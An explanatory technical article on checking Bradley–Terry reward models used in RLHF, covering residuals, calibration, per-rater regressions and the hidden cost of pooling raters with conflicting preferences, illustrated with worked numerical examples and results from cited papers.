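# Checking Bradley–Terry reward models by rater, prompt category and time

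## What a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts and what it leaves out

A reward model gives a language model's answer to a prompt a number, called the reward. Developers train it on the choices of human raters, who read a prompt and a pair of answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The developers then tune the language model towards answers with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard reward model uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that sports analysts use to rank teams from match results. The formula also gives a probability for each choice, which anyone with a record of the choices can check.

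### From two rewards to a probability

The predicted probability that a rater chooses A depends on the two rewards, r_A and r_B, in this way:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 1.2. The difference is 0.8 and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. Out of a hundred choices on pairs like this one, about 69 should go to A. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5.

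The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 0.69, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of the difference and changes the probability to 0.31. Because of this symmetry, the formula cannot represent a habit such as picking whichever answer appears first on the screen.

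Training works backwards from choices to rewards. For each choice on record, the developer computes the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater actually chose, and takes the negative logarithm:

loss = −log P(chosen answer) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

In the example, a choice of A adds 0.37 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.17. The training algorithm adjusts the rewards to make the sum over all choices as small as it can.

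This is logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as its length or the number of sources it cites. The difference in rewards is then the same weighted sum applied to the differences in features, and it equals the log-odds of A, log(P/(1 − P)). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this version back to work by Springall in 1973. A modern reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, but the developer is still fitting a classifier with the same loss, so the tools statisticians use to look for faults in a logistic regression also apply to reward models.

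### What the loss never receives

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer a rater preferred, and the answer the rater rejected. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the data this way in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and remark that the approach treats raters as interchangeable. The data don't record who made each choice, so two hundred choices by one person enter the sum exactly as two hundred choices by two hundred people would. The result is a pooled model, whose predicted probability is best read as the chance that a rater drawn at random from the pool would choose A.

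Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. Every answer has a single true reward. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's reward and always picks the answer with the higher total, so the randomness in the choices comes from the biases. For every pair, the difference between the two biases is an independent draw from a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, knowing who made a choice would not help to predict it.

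The Bradley–Terry model treats comparisons as independent draws, which is doubtful because raters' preferences persist. A rater who dislikes long answers on Monday will probably dislike them on Tuesday. This matters more when a few raters supply most of the comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected the widely used HH-RLHF dataset, reports that at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

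### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the raters' choices but is absent from the reward model's input.

Two raters compare answers to the prompt "How do I get into my flat without a key?" Answer A explains how to slip the latch with a plastic card, and answer B declines and recommends a locksmith. One rater has instructions to pick the more helpful answer and picks A, while the other has instructions to pick the less harmful answer and picks B. Both choose carefully and would make the same choice again. The pooled training data contain one vote for each answer, so a model that doesn't distinguish between raters can do no better than predict a 0.5 probability that A is preferred. If 70% of the choices on such pairs came from raters with the helpfulness instructions, the best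 prediction would be 0.7, the same as if every rater had a 70% chance of picking A.

The HH-RLHF dataset is a mixture of this kind. In one part, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other they judged which answer was more harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They then tested all three on pairs of one safe answer and one "jailbreak", harmful content that a trick prompt had drawn out of a chatbot.

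| Training data | Prefers the jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was about four points less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model. Someone who saw only its helpfulness accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that two sets of instructions conflicted in the data, or that the model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreak cases.

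Instructions are only one source of hidden context. The rater's identity is another whenever a developer combines the data anonymously, and so is the date if choices drift with the month or the day of the week. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example that whether a person is left- or right-handed may decide on which side they want a robot to pass them a cup. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the concept broadly enough to include a rater's passing errors, and they say developers nearly always train with some hidden context. Its existence is therefore unsurprising, and the useful question is whether any of it is stable enough, and tied closely enough to something on record, to push choices away from the predictions in a consistent direction.

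The same paper proves that when raters' choices conflict, a pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to another one picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for any answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that in practice this ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some raters strongly want and others strongly reject.

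In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for low-income students, so the pooled model gives that information a low reward. The few students who need the grant need it badly, but a choice between two answers records only which one they preferred, not how much it mattered to them. The model has summarised the votes correctly, but it would be a mistake to take the summary for everyone's opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point when it denies that pooling recovers a neutral "human preference".

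### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Three measures of how well a reward model predicts choices come up constantly, and they are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the rater picked the answer with the higher reward. It ignores how confident the prediction was. Log loss is the training loss averaged per choice, ideally over choices not used in training, and lower is better. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among pairs where the model gives A a 0.7 probability of being chosen, raters should choose A about 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a weather forecast, where rain should fall on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A simple measure of miscalibration groups the pairs by predicted probability, takes the distance between the average prediction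 and the observed frequency in each group, and averages those distances, giving larger groups more weight.

Here are ten invented choices, with the probability of A according to three invented models.

| Pair | Rater chose | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 4 | A | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
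| 5 | B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 6 | B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 7 | B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 8 | B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 9 | B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 10 | A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| **Log loss** | | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| **Calibration gap** | | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

Models P and Q favour the same answer in every pair, so their accuracy is identical. But Model Q puts 99% on answers that raters chose only 80% of the time. Its two confident misses, on pairs 5 and 10, cost so much that its log loss is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by predicting 0.5 for everything. Model R is perfectly calibrated and not much use: its 60% predictions come true 60% of the time, and it never gets further from a coin toss than that. (Ten choices are of course far too few to judge anybody's calibration. The numbers come out even because the example needs them to.)

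Real reward models show the same separation between calibration and accuracy, but less strongly. Thies and colleagues examined models from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark on which a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, with exceptions. Calibration also matters in itself because the rewards are used to steer the language model. If the probabilities are wrong, a gain in reward no longer corresponds to the gain in human approval that the formula predicts.

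### What the dataset has to record

The table doesn't show who made each choice. If one person made only choices 5 and 10, the two that Model P got wrong, then Model P was wrong about that person every time. Its accuracy, log loss and calibration gap would still be the same, because none of them depends on who chose. Two errors in two choices could easily be chance, but two hundred in two hundred would be hard to attribute to chance.

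*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with a painting of a river at night. In one population, half the viewers find the scene peaceful and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In a second population, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A prediction of 50% is calibrated in both populations, and a training method that scores one prediction against one choice at a time cannot distinguish them. By the paper's formula, pooling lowers the average log score by the mutual information between the choice and the belief behind it, which is how much knowing a person's belief would improve the prediction. This loss is zero for the torn viewers. For the two raters and the locked flat, it is log 2, or 0.69 per choice, if choices come from both sets of instructions equally often. That is the pooled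 model's entire loss on that pair.

Checking for this problem in real data requires columns that the training loss doesn't use. The first is a rater identifier, which can be a pseudonym as long as it stays the same across a person's choices. Each person must also make enough choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that many large datasets don't meet one of these two requirements. The data must also include each prompt's category, or at least its text, so that someone can sort the prompts later.

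A Bradley–Terry reward model also leaves out when each choice was made. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, that their work probably improved, and that Anthropic updated the models that wrote the answers about once a week for the last batch of data. Early and late choices may differ in all these ways, and without timestamps nobody can tell which choices are which.

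The dataset must also keep each rater's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce several raters' choices on a pair to a majority vote before training, and the disagreement then cannot be recovered.

Using these columns, one can group the data by rater, prompt category or period and compare the predicted probabilities with the observed choices in each group. This can reveal mismatches that one overall figure cannot.

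## Residuals for pairwise choices

The simplest way to compare a prediction with a choice is to subtract. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, and take away p, the predicted probability of A:

raw residual = choice − p

For the pair with rewards of 2.0 and 1.2, p is 0.69. The residual is +0.31 when a rater chooses A and −0.69 when a rater chooses B. If 69 out of 100 raters choose A, as predicted, the residuals add up to zero.

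A choice of B is unremarkable on this pair, but it would be a surprise if the model had given A a probability of 0.95. The standardised residual allows for this by dividing by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p:

standardised residual = (choice − p) / √(p(1 − p))

| Predicted probability of A | Rater chose | Raw residual | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | +0.50 | +1.00 |
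| 0.69 | A | +0.31 | +0.67 |
| 0.69 | B | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| 0.95 | A | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| 0.95 | B | −0.95 | −4.36 |

When the predicted probabilities are right, standardised residuals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever p is. In a Bradley–Terry model, the standardised residual is exp(−(r_A − r_B)/2) if the rater chose A and −exp((r_A − r_B)/2) if the rater chose B. When the rater chooses the response with the lower reward, the size of the residual therefore grows exponentially with the reward difference. If p = 0.99 and the rater chooses B, the residual is −9.95. Standardised residuals are therefore good for finding individual choices to reread, but a few large ones can dominate an average. Averages of raw residuals are easier to interpret. A mean of +0.10 means that raters chose A ten more times per hundred than the model predicted.

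You can learn very little from one residual, because the choice is always 0 or 1 and the prediction is almost always in between. Statisticians who study rankings therefore add up repeated comparisons of the same two items. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (Mollica and Tardella, 2020) describes a check that Cohen and Mallows proposed in 1983. For every pair of items, it counts the people who ranked the first above the second, subtracts the number expected under the model, and standardises the difference. That works when hundreds of people rank the same handful of items. In a preference dataset for a language model, a pair may have only one choice, so the residuals have to be averaged over different pairs, and the average then depends on which answer in each pair is called A.

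### Which answer is A?

Swapping the labels on a pair turns a choice of A into a choice of B and p into 1 − p, so the residual changes sign but keeps its size, even though the rater and the model haven't changed. Predictions of a disease don't have this problem, because 1 always means that the patient has the disease. With pairs, the mean residual has no meaning without an orientation, the rule that decides which answer counts as A.

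Suppose A is the answer on the left of the screen, the developer randomises the sides, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. If a rater always picks the longer answer, the residual is +0.5 when that answer is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. Each happens about half the time, so the mean is close to zero. The same is true for a rater who always picks the shorter answer. Averaging cancels every preference except one for a side of the screen. A rater who picks the left-hand answer 60% of the time, whatever it contains, has a mean residual of about +0.10.

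That habit is worth measuring. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a package for the statistical language R, adds a term for it:

log-odds of A = r_A − r_B + δz

Here z is 1 if A has the favoured position and −1 if B has it. The guide's example is home advantage in baseball, where the δ estimate is 0.30. This multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35, so a home team wins about 57.5% of its games against an equally good visitor. A model without the term would predict 50% and leave a mean residual of +0.075 on such games if A is always the home team.

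Many preference datasets don't keep the screen order. They store the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second. If A is the first answer on file, every choice is 1 and every residual is 1 − p, which is positive. The guide's data on lizard fights also list the winner first, and the first four residuals it prints range from 0.153 to 0.664. With this layout, a positive mean isn't evidence of a fault. Even when a model's probabilities for a pair are exactly right, the expected residual is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.43 at p = 0.69 and 0.18 at p = 0.9.

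Zhou and Biyik (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They train reward models for robot control from a small number of comparisons and test calibration with reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against predicted probabilities. Their dataset always puts the preferred item second and gives it the label 1. They explain that the diagrams cover only half of the probability range because every label is 1.

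For testing confidence the missing half is no great loss, since a prediction of 0.3 for one answer is a prediction of 0.7 for the other. But the half-range diagram can't show whether the errors lean towards one side of the screen or towards longer answers. (Grouping the pairs by the probability of the chosen answer would be worse. With labels that are always 1, the observed frequency is 100% in every group.)

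The fix is to pick A by a rule that doesn't depend on which response the rater chose. Tossing a coin for each pair satisfies this, but the raters' preferences then average out again and don't show in the residuals. A better rule uses the feature being tested. For example, A can be the response the model scores higher, to test the model's confidence, or the longer response, to test whether raters favor length. Screen position has to be recorded when the choice is made because, unlike length, it can't be recomputed from the stored text.

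### Orienting towards the model's favourite

Let A be the answer with the higher reward. Every p is then at least 0.5, and the mean residual equals the model's accuracy minus its average confidence. In the earlier table of ten choices, the mean residual is zero for Model P and −0.19 for Model Q. A negative mean is a sign of overconfidence, and a positive mean of underconfidence.

The same calculation works for one rater at a time. A rater with a mean residual of −0.15 chooses the response the model scores higher 15 fewer times per hundred comparisons than predicted. The rater may be careless or may have different preferences, and it takes further evidence to tell which. A rater with a mean of zero can still differ from the model's predictions, because positive and negative residuals can cancel out.

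### Orienting by an attribute

Let A be the longer answer, whichever one the model favours. A rater's mean residual is then the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer, minus the share the model predicted. If it is positive, the rater likes length more than the model predicts. A can also be the more cautious answer, or the one that agrees more with the user's opinion. In each case, the mean leaves out pairs in which the two answers are equal on the attribute.

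*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives the general condition for adding such an attribute to the model. The attribute's value must change sign when the two items swap places, because whatever helps one item hurts the other. The difference in length meets this condition. So does the difference in screen position, if the item listed first scores 1 and the other scores 0.

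Length is the obvious attribute to try first because it is easy to measure and often correlates with winning. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that preferred answers were systematically longer and interpreted this as a bias towards verbosity, which does not necessarily accompany greater safety.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, training sets the weights so that multiplying each residual by the difference in a feature, then summing over all the training choices, gives zero. (A penalty on large weights disturbs this slightly.) Over the whole dataset, the residuals therefore can't trend with any feature in the model, but they can trend with a missing one and so reveal a taste that the model doesn't capture. The R guide fits the lizard fights using only body length and plots the residuals against a measurement of throat colour. The points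 slope clearly upwards because throat colour helps to predict who wins. After the colour measurements go into the model, regressing the residuals on one of them gives a slope of zero.

A neural reward model reads the whole text of an answer, so it can learn a preference for length without anyone adding length as a feature. If it has learned the rater pool's average preference, the residuals oriented by length will roughly cancel over the pool. Someone who computes only the overall mean will then find nothing wrong, even if individual raters are far from that average.

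### The length example in full

Suppose the answers in each pair differ only in length. Half the raters choose the longer answer with probability 0.9, and the other half choose it with probability 0.1. Each rater makes 100 choices. Across the pool, raters choose the longer answer (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 50% of the time, so a pooled model does best by giving both answers the same reward and predicting 0.5.

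Two fitted rewards are hardly ever equal, so in practice one answer in every pair, the favourite, still has a higher reward, by a negligible margin unrelated to length. The favourite is the longer answer in about half of each rater's 100 pairs. With an even split, a rater who likes long answers chooses the favourite in 45 of the 50 pairs where it is longer and 5 of the 50 where it is shorter, which gives the predicted total of 50. A rater who likes short answers chooses it in 5 of the first group and 45 of the second, also a total of 50, so both raters have a mean residual of zero.

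Now let A be the longer answer. The first rater chose it 90 times and the model predicted 50, so the first rater's mean residual is +0.4. The second rater chose it 10 times, so the second rater's mean residual is −0.4.

| Answer called A | Raters who like long answers | Raters who like short answers | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side of the screen, sides randomised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen answer | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
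| Model's favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer answer | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The disagreement appears only when we separate the raters and orient the residuals by length. Orienting by length but pooling the raters gives zero, as does separating the raters but orienting towards the favourite.

The same result holds when the model favours one answer instead of predicting 0.5. Suppose the answers also differ in quality, independently of length, and every rater adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the better answer. A rater's preference about length still adds or subtracts log 9, or about 2.2. A rater who likes long answers now chooses the better answer with probability 0.96 when it is longer and 0.23 when it is shorter, for an average of 0.60. For a rater who likes short answers, the two probabilities are swapped and the average is the same. The pooled model correctly predicts 0.60 for the better answer, so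 residuals oriented towards that answer average zero for every rater. Residuals oriented towards the longer answer average +0.36 for raters who like long answers and −0.36 for those who like short ones.

The balance between the two camps hides the disagreement. If 60% of the raters in the original example liked long answers, the pooled model would predict a probability of 0.58 for the longer answer in every pair. The longer answer would always be the favourite, so either orientation would give mean residuals of +0.32 for the camp that likes long answers and −0.48 for the other. Real pools presumably fall in between, with camps of unequal size and favourites that depend partly on length, so orienting towards the favourite will usually show some of the disagreement but understate it.

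### A regression for each rater

Mean residuals test one thing at a time. A logistic regression on a single rater's choices can test confidence and taste together:

log-odds that the rater chooses A = b × (r_A − r_B) + c × (x_A − x_B)

The first difference is the predicted log-odds. The second is in the attribute, such as length in hundreds of words. The regression estimates b and c while the reward model stays fixed.

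The coefficient b is the calibration slope, which medical statisticians use routinely. For example, *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* estimates it by regressing the outcome on the log-odds of the predictions. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give its target value as 1. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1. The same paper reports a slope of 0.63 for a heart-disease model tested on patients in Innsbruck. If a rater's choices had that slope and the rater had no separate preference for length, answers with a predicted probability of 0.88 would win only 78% of the time.

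The coefficient c measures the rater's preference for the attribute beyond what the rewards already account for. If c is 0.4, each additional 100 words multiplies the rater's odds of choosing an answer by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, at a given difference in reward. If the pooled model's rewards already reflect most people's preference for longer answers, a c of zero means that this rater likes them as much as the pool does, and a rater with a negative c may still like them, but a little less than the pool does.

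| b | c | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The pooled model describes this rater, as far as this regression can show |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | The rater leans the same way as the model, but less strongly than predicted |
| 0 | 0 | Neither the rewards nor the attribute helps to predict the choices |
| Below 0 | 0 | The rater tends to choose the answer with the lower reward |
| 1 | Not 0 | The rewards are on the right scale, but the rater has a further taste for or against the attribute |

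The two coefficients need to be read together. In the example with both quality and length, a regression without the attribute gives b = 1 for every rater, which looks perfect. Adding the attribute gives c = +2.2 for one camp and −2.2 for the other, and b rises to about 2.6. It rises because the model is underconfident about quality, which all the raters value equally. Being the better answer adds 1.0 to the log-odds that any rater chooses it, but the model's figure is only 0.39 because it pools people with opposite tastes for length. In the simpler example, where the answers differ only in length, the rewards are practically equal in every pair, so b can't be estimated and only c is informative.

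The medical version of this regression also has an intercept, with a target value of 0, which shows whether the predictions are too high or too low in general. For pairs it has to go. Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Pairs Trading to Gambling Markets*, explain why for a model that compares two election candidates: swapping the candidates should reverse the score, and a constant that stays the same after the swap prevents this. (Someone who has recorded the screen order and wants to measure the habit of picking one side should add the δz term, which does change sign.)

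Without an intercept, the estimates of b and c don't depend on which answer is labelled first, because swapping the labels changes the sign of both differences. The chosen answer can therefore be listed first in every pair. With an intercept, the regression would fail on data in that layout, because raising the intercept would always improve the fit. Some software gives an error when all outcomes are 1, even without an intercept, and swapping the labels on a random half of the pairs solves that.

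If a rater always picks the longer answer, the estimate of c can grow without limit. Such estimates are usually large, with far larger standard errors. In the R guide, for example, one lizard has an estimated ability of about 37 with a standard error of nearly 39 million. The guide recommends bias-reduced estimation, which keeps every coefficient finite.

The intercept and slope are also a crude summary of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that both can be good while the full calibration curve strays from the diagonal. They mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for drawing that curve precisely. Most raters will never make that many choices, so the regression is often the best check available for an individual rater.

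### Ties and strength of preference

In some datasets, raters can call a pair a tie. The easiest treatment is to count a tie as half a choice for each answer, which makes the residual 0.5 − p, or −0.19 when p = 0.69. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* calls this crude, but reports that in its examples the results, after rescaling, are very similar to those of more sophisticated published analyses. Half-choices also distort the standardised residual, because ties make the outcomes less variable than p(1 − p) implies. If p is 0.5 and a fifth of the choices are ties, the variance is 0.20 instead of 0.25. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) proposed models that give ties their own probability.

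Liu and colleagues drop ties instead. This is defensible when ties are rare, but it removes the pairs for which a prediction near 0.5 was most appropriate. If one rater calls a tie on a third of the pairs and another never does, dropping ties also means comparing the two raters on different kinds of pairs.

Other datasets record how strongly the rater preferred an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and asked ten participants to repeat their judgements after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

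Keeping only strong preferences is sensible for measuring accuracy on clear cases, but it can mislead a calibration check. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every choice predicts how often A wins among all choices on similar pairs, including slight preferences. Among strong preferences alone, the favourite will probably win more often than the model predicts, so a well-calibrated model will look underconfident. It is safer to compute the residuals from the direction of every choice and keep the strength as a separate column.

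### The cost of naming the attribute

Both the residuals oriented by an attribute and the coefficient c require someone to say in advance what the raters might disagree about. Testing the rater's characteristics directly can't replace this step, because a rater's age or profession is the same for both answers and cancels out of the difference. Such a characteristic can only affect the choice by changing how much some property of the answers matters. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* illustrates this with 303 students who compared six European business schools. A student's knowledge of French enters the model only in combination with particular schools, such as the one in Paris.

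The check finds no problem if the pairs are oriented by the wrong attribute. If someone orients the pairs in the length example by politeness, and politeness is unrelated to length, every rater's mean residual is zero, even though the pooled model is off by 40 percentage points for each of them in every pair. A clean result therefore rules out only the attributes someone tested, and only as well as they could measure them. Length is easy to measure by counting words, but deciding which of two answers is more cautious takes a classifier or another round of human judgement, and errors in that step usually pull c towards zero.

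Testing twenty attributes for each of a hundred raters takes 2,000 tests, and about 100 of them would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no rater differed from the pool. One remedy is to search for promising attributes in one part of the data and test them in another.

A test can correctly detect a rater's preference but attribute it to the wrong feature. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging the quality of written work, the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. On those pairs, a rater with a residual of +0.2 towards the longer answer might like length or might be good at recognising quality. *JudgmentBench* tried to separate the two by having raters judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, but warns that rewriting an answer to a word count can also change its quality. Most preference datasets have no such second round,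 so a positive c for length shows only that the rater favours something that goes with longer answers.

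## How a model can be calibrated overall and wrong for its raters

Suppose every pair contains a cautious answer, A, and a bolder one that is equally good in all other respects. Cautious raters make 70% of the choices and pick A with probability 0.9. Bold raters make the other 30% and pick A with probability 0.2. In 1,000 choices, the cautious raters pick A 630 times out of 700 and the bold raters pick it 60 times out of 300, for a total of 690. The pooled model therefore fits best with a reward difference of 0.80, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69.

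This model is perfectly calibrated overall, since raters choose A in 69% of the pairs predicted at 0.69. Its accuracy is also 69%, the highest possible for a model that receives only the two answers, because the pairs are all alike and the best guess is always the cautious answer. But no rater in the pool chooses A with probability 0.69. The mean residual is +0.21 in the cautious camp and −0.49 in the bold camp, and these cancel in the overall mean because 0.7 × 0.21 and 0.3 × 0.49 are both 0.147. *PEBS* (2026) objects to pooled reward models because they fit an average rater who corresponds to no actual rater, and it proposes a separate calibration for each rater.

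The model is also wrong more often for the bold camp. It scores the cautious answer higher, but the bold camp rejects that answer four times out of five, so the model's accuracy is 20% for the bold camp and 90% for the other.

### Two pools with the same scores

Compare a pool in which there are no camps and every rater chooses A with probability 0.69.

| | Two camps | Everyone at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
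| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Log loss | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Overall calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean residual of a single rater | +0.21 or −0.49 | 0 |
| Best log loss for a model told who is choosing | 0.378 | 0.619 |

Developers normally report the top three rows, which are identical across the pools. A million more choices would only make the estimate of 0.69 more precise. Sorting the choices by rater reveals the difference between the pools.

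The same problem can occur in classifiers that don't model preferences. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated classifier that gives each person in a group a 0.6 probability of having cancer. Sixty per cent of the group have it, but the group may contain one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do. They also construct a classifier that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, but gives the wrong probability in every case. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the confidence scores of language models.

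### What pooling costs

The last row of the table puts a price on not knowing the rater. The pooled model's expected log loss is

−0.69 log 0.69 − 0.31 log 0.31 = 0.619

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that knew the camp would predict 0.9 or 0.2, with a loss of 0.325 for the cautious camp and 0.500 for the bold one. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.500 = 0.378. The difference, 0.241 nats per choice, is the mutual information between choice and camp.

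Pooling raises the average loss per choice by 0.126 nats for the cautious camp and 0.511 nats for the bold camp. The bold raters make 30% of the choices but account for 63% of the overall increase. Their average loss under the pooled model is 1.01 nats, well above the 0.69 nats they would have if the model predicted 50% for every choice.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a general formula that splits the expected log loss into three parts:

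log loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss comes from cases that share a prediction but have different true probabilities. For the two camps, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.241 and the irreducible loss is 0.378. For the pool where everyone is at 0.69, they are 0, 0 and 0.619. However, the formula defines the true probability by the classifier's input, and for a reward model given only the two answers, that probability is 0.69. The 0.241 is therefore a grouping loss only if we count the rater as part of the case.

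Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that the average gap between predictions and group frequencies is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of the best predictor that is given the group. Their constant is too large to help here, since it allows a gap above 1. Pinsker's inequality limits the average gap to √(0.241/2), or 0.35, and the actual average gap is 0.7 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.29. A small excess loss from pooling therefore guarantees that the groups are close to calibrated on average, though a small group can still be far off.

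In the same paper, ordinary training on census records and on data about defendants awaiting trial produced scores that were fairly close to calibrated for many groups, even when group membership was not an input. This is evidence against worrying too much, but I find it less reassuring for reward models because the excess loss in the theorem may be large when the group matters to the outcome and the inputs don't encode it.

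Census and court records contain a lot of information about which group a person belongs to. But when a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, the text of a pair contains no information about who will judge it. When chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, the text may contain more information about the rater.

### What recorded labels recover

A dataset won't have a column for the camp, but it may record each rater's country, age or political party. Li and colleagues split the cost of pooling accordingly:

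I(choice; belief) = I(choice; label) + I(choice; belief | label)

Here I stands for mutual information, the belief is whatever underlies the choice (in the example, the camp), and the label is what the dataset records. A model that receives the label can recover the first term on the right but not the second, because people with the same label still disagree. The formula holds if the label adds no information about the choice once we know the belief.

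Suppose a label matches the rater's camp 80% of the time. Raters labelled "cautious" choose A with probability 0.83, and those labelled "bold" with probability 0.46. Giving the model this label lowers the log loss by 0.077 nats, less than a third of the extra loss from ignoring the camps. The other 0.165 nats remain because each label includes raters from both camps. A rater identifier would remove all of the extra loss, given enough choices per person, because each rater belongs to one camp.

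Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a parallel result: splitting the data in any way gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. A breakdown by label can show that pooling costs at least so much, but it can't show that the cost is small. (With few choices per label the estimate runs high, since chance differences between labels look like information.)

Li and colleagues tested a training method built on this idea, Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO). A language model reads a question, lists up to four beliefs that people might hold about it, estimates how common each one is, and predicts how its holders would choose. During training, Bayes' rule credits each observed choice mainly to the beliefs that made it likely. The main test used five collections of human answers, with several options per question instead of pairs. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and observed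 choices, computed for each label and averaged. It is zero for a perfect match. These are the results for the larger of two starting models:

| Benchmark | Recorded label | Label information (bits) | Best alternative | BGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US survey questions | Political party | 0.035 | 0.0428 | 0.0240 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, international surveys | Country | 0.069 | 0.0576 | 0.0447 |
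| DICES, chatbot safety | Race | 0.057 | 0.0560 | 0.0402 |
| ArtELingo, emotions about paintings | Language | 0.563 | 0.3160 | 0.3020 |
| PARA, photo aesthetics | Photographic experience | 0.211 | 0.2196 | 0.2034 |

BGPO did best on all five benchmarks, with a 44% reduction on OpinionQA and much smaller reductions on the image benchmarks. But its predictions for all raters together also improved, from 0.0352 to 0.0196 on OpinionQA, so part of the gain for each party probably comes from predicting everybody better. By a separate measure, BGPO's predictions used 56% of the label's information on OpinionQA, compared with 22% for the next best method, and between 3% and 28% on the other four benchmarks.

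In the label information column, the most informative label available for each of the three text benchmarks provided at most 0.07 bits (under 0.05 nats), compared with 0.11 bits for the imaginary 80% label. Breaking down a reward model's residuals by party or country may therefore show little even where people disagree a lot.

A synthetic test comes closest to the case of the two camps. Each simulated rater follows a known rule, such as picking the red object in a picture, and has a label that matches the rule 70% of the time. When Li and colleagues credited choices by label alone instead of by Bayes' rule, the divergence for each label rose from 0.058 to 0.128, while the overall divergence barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.040.

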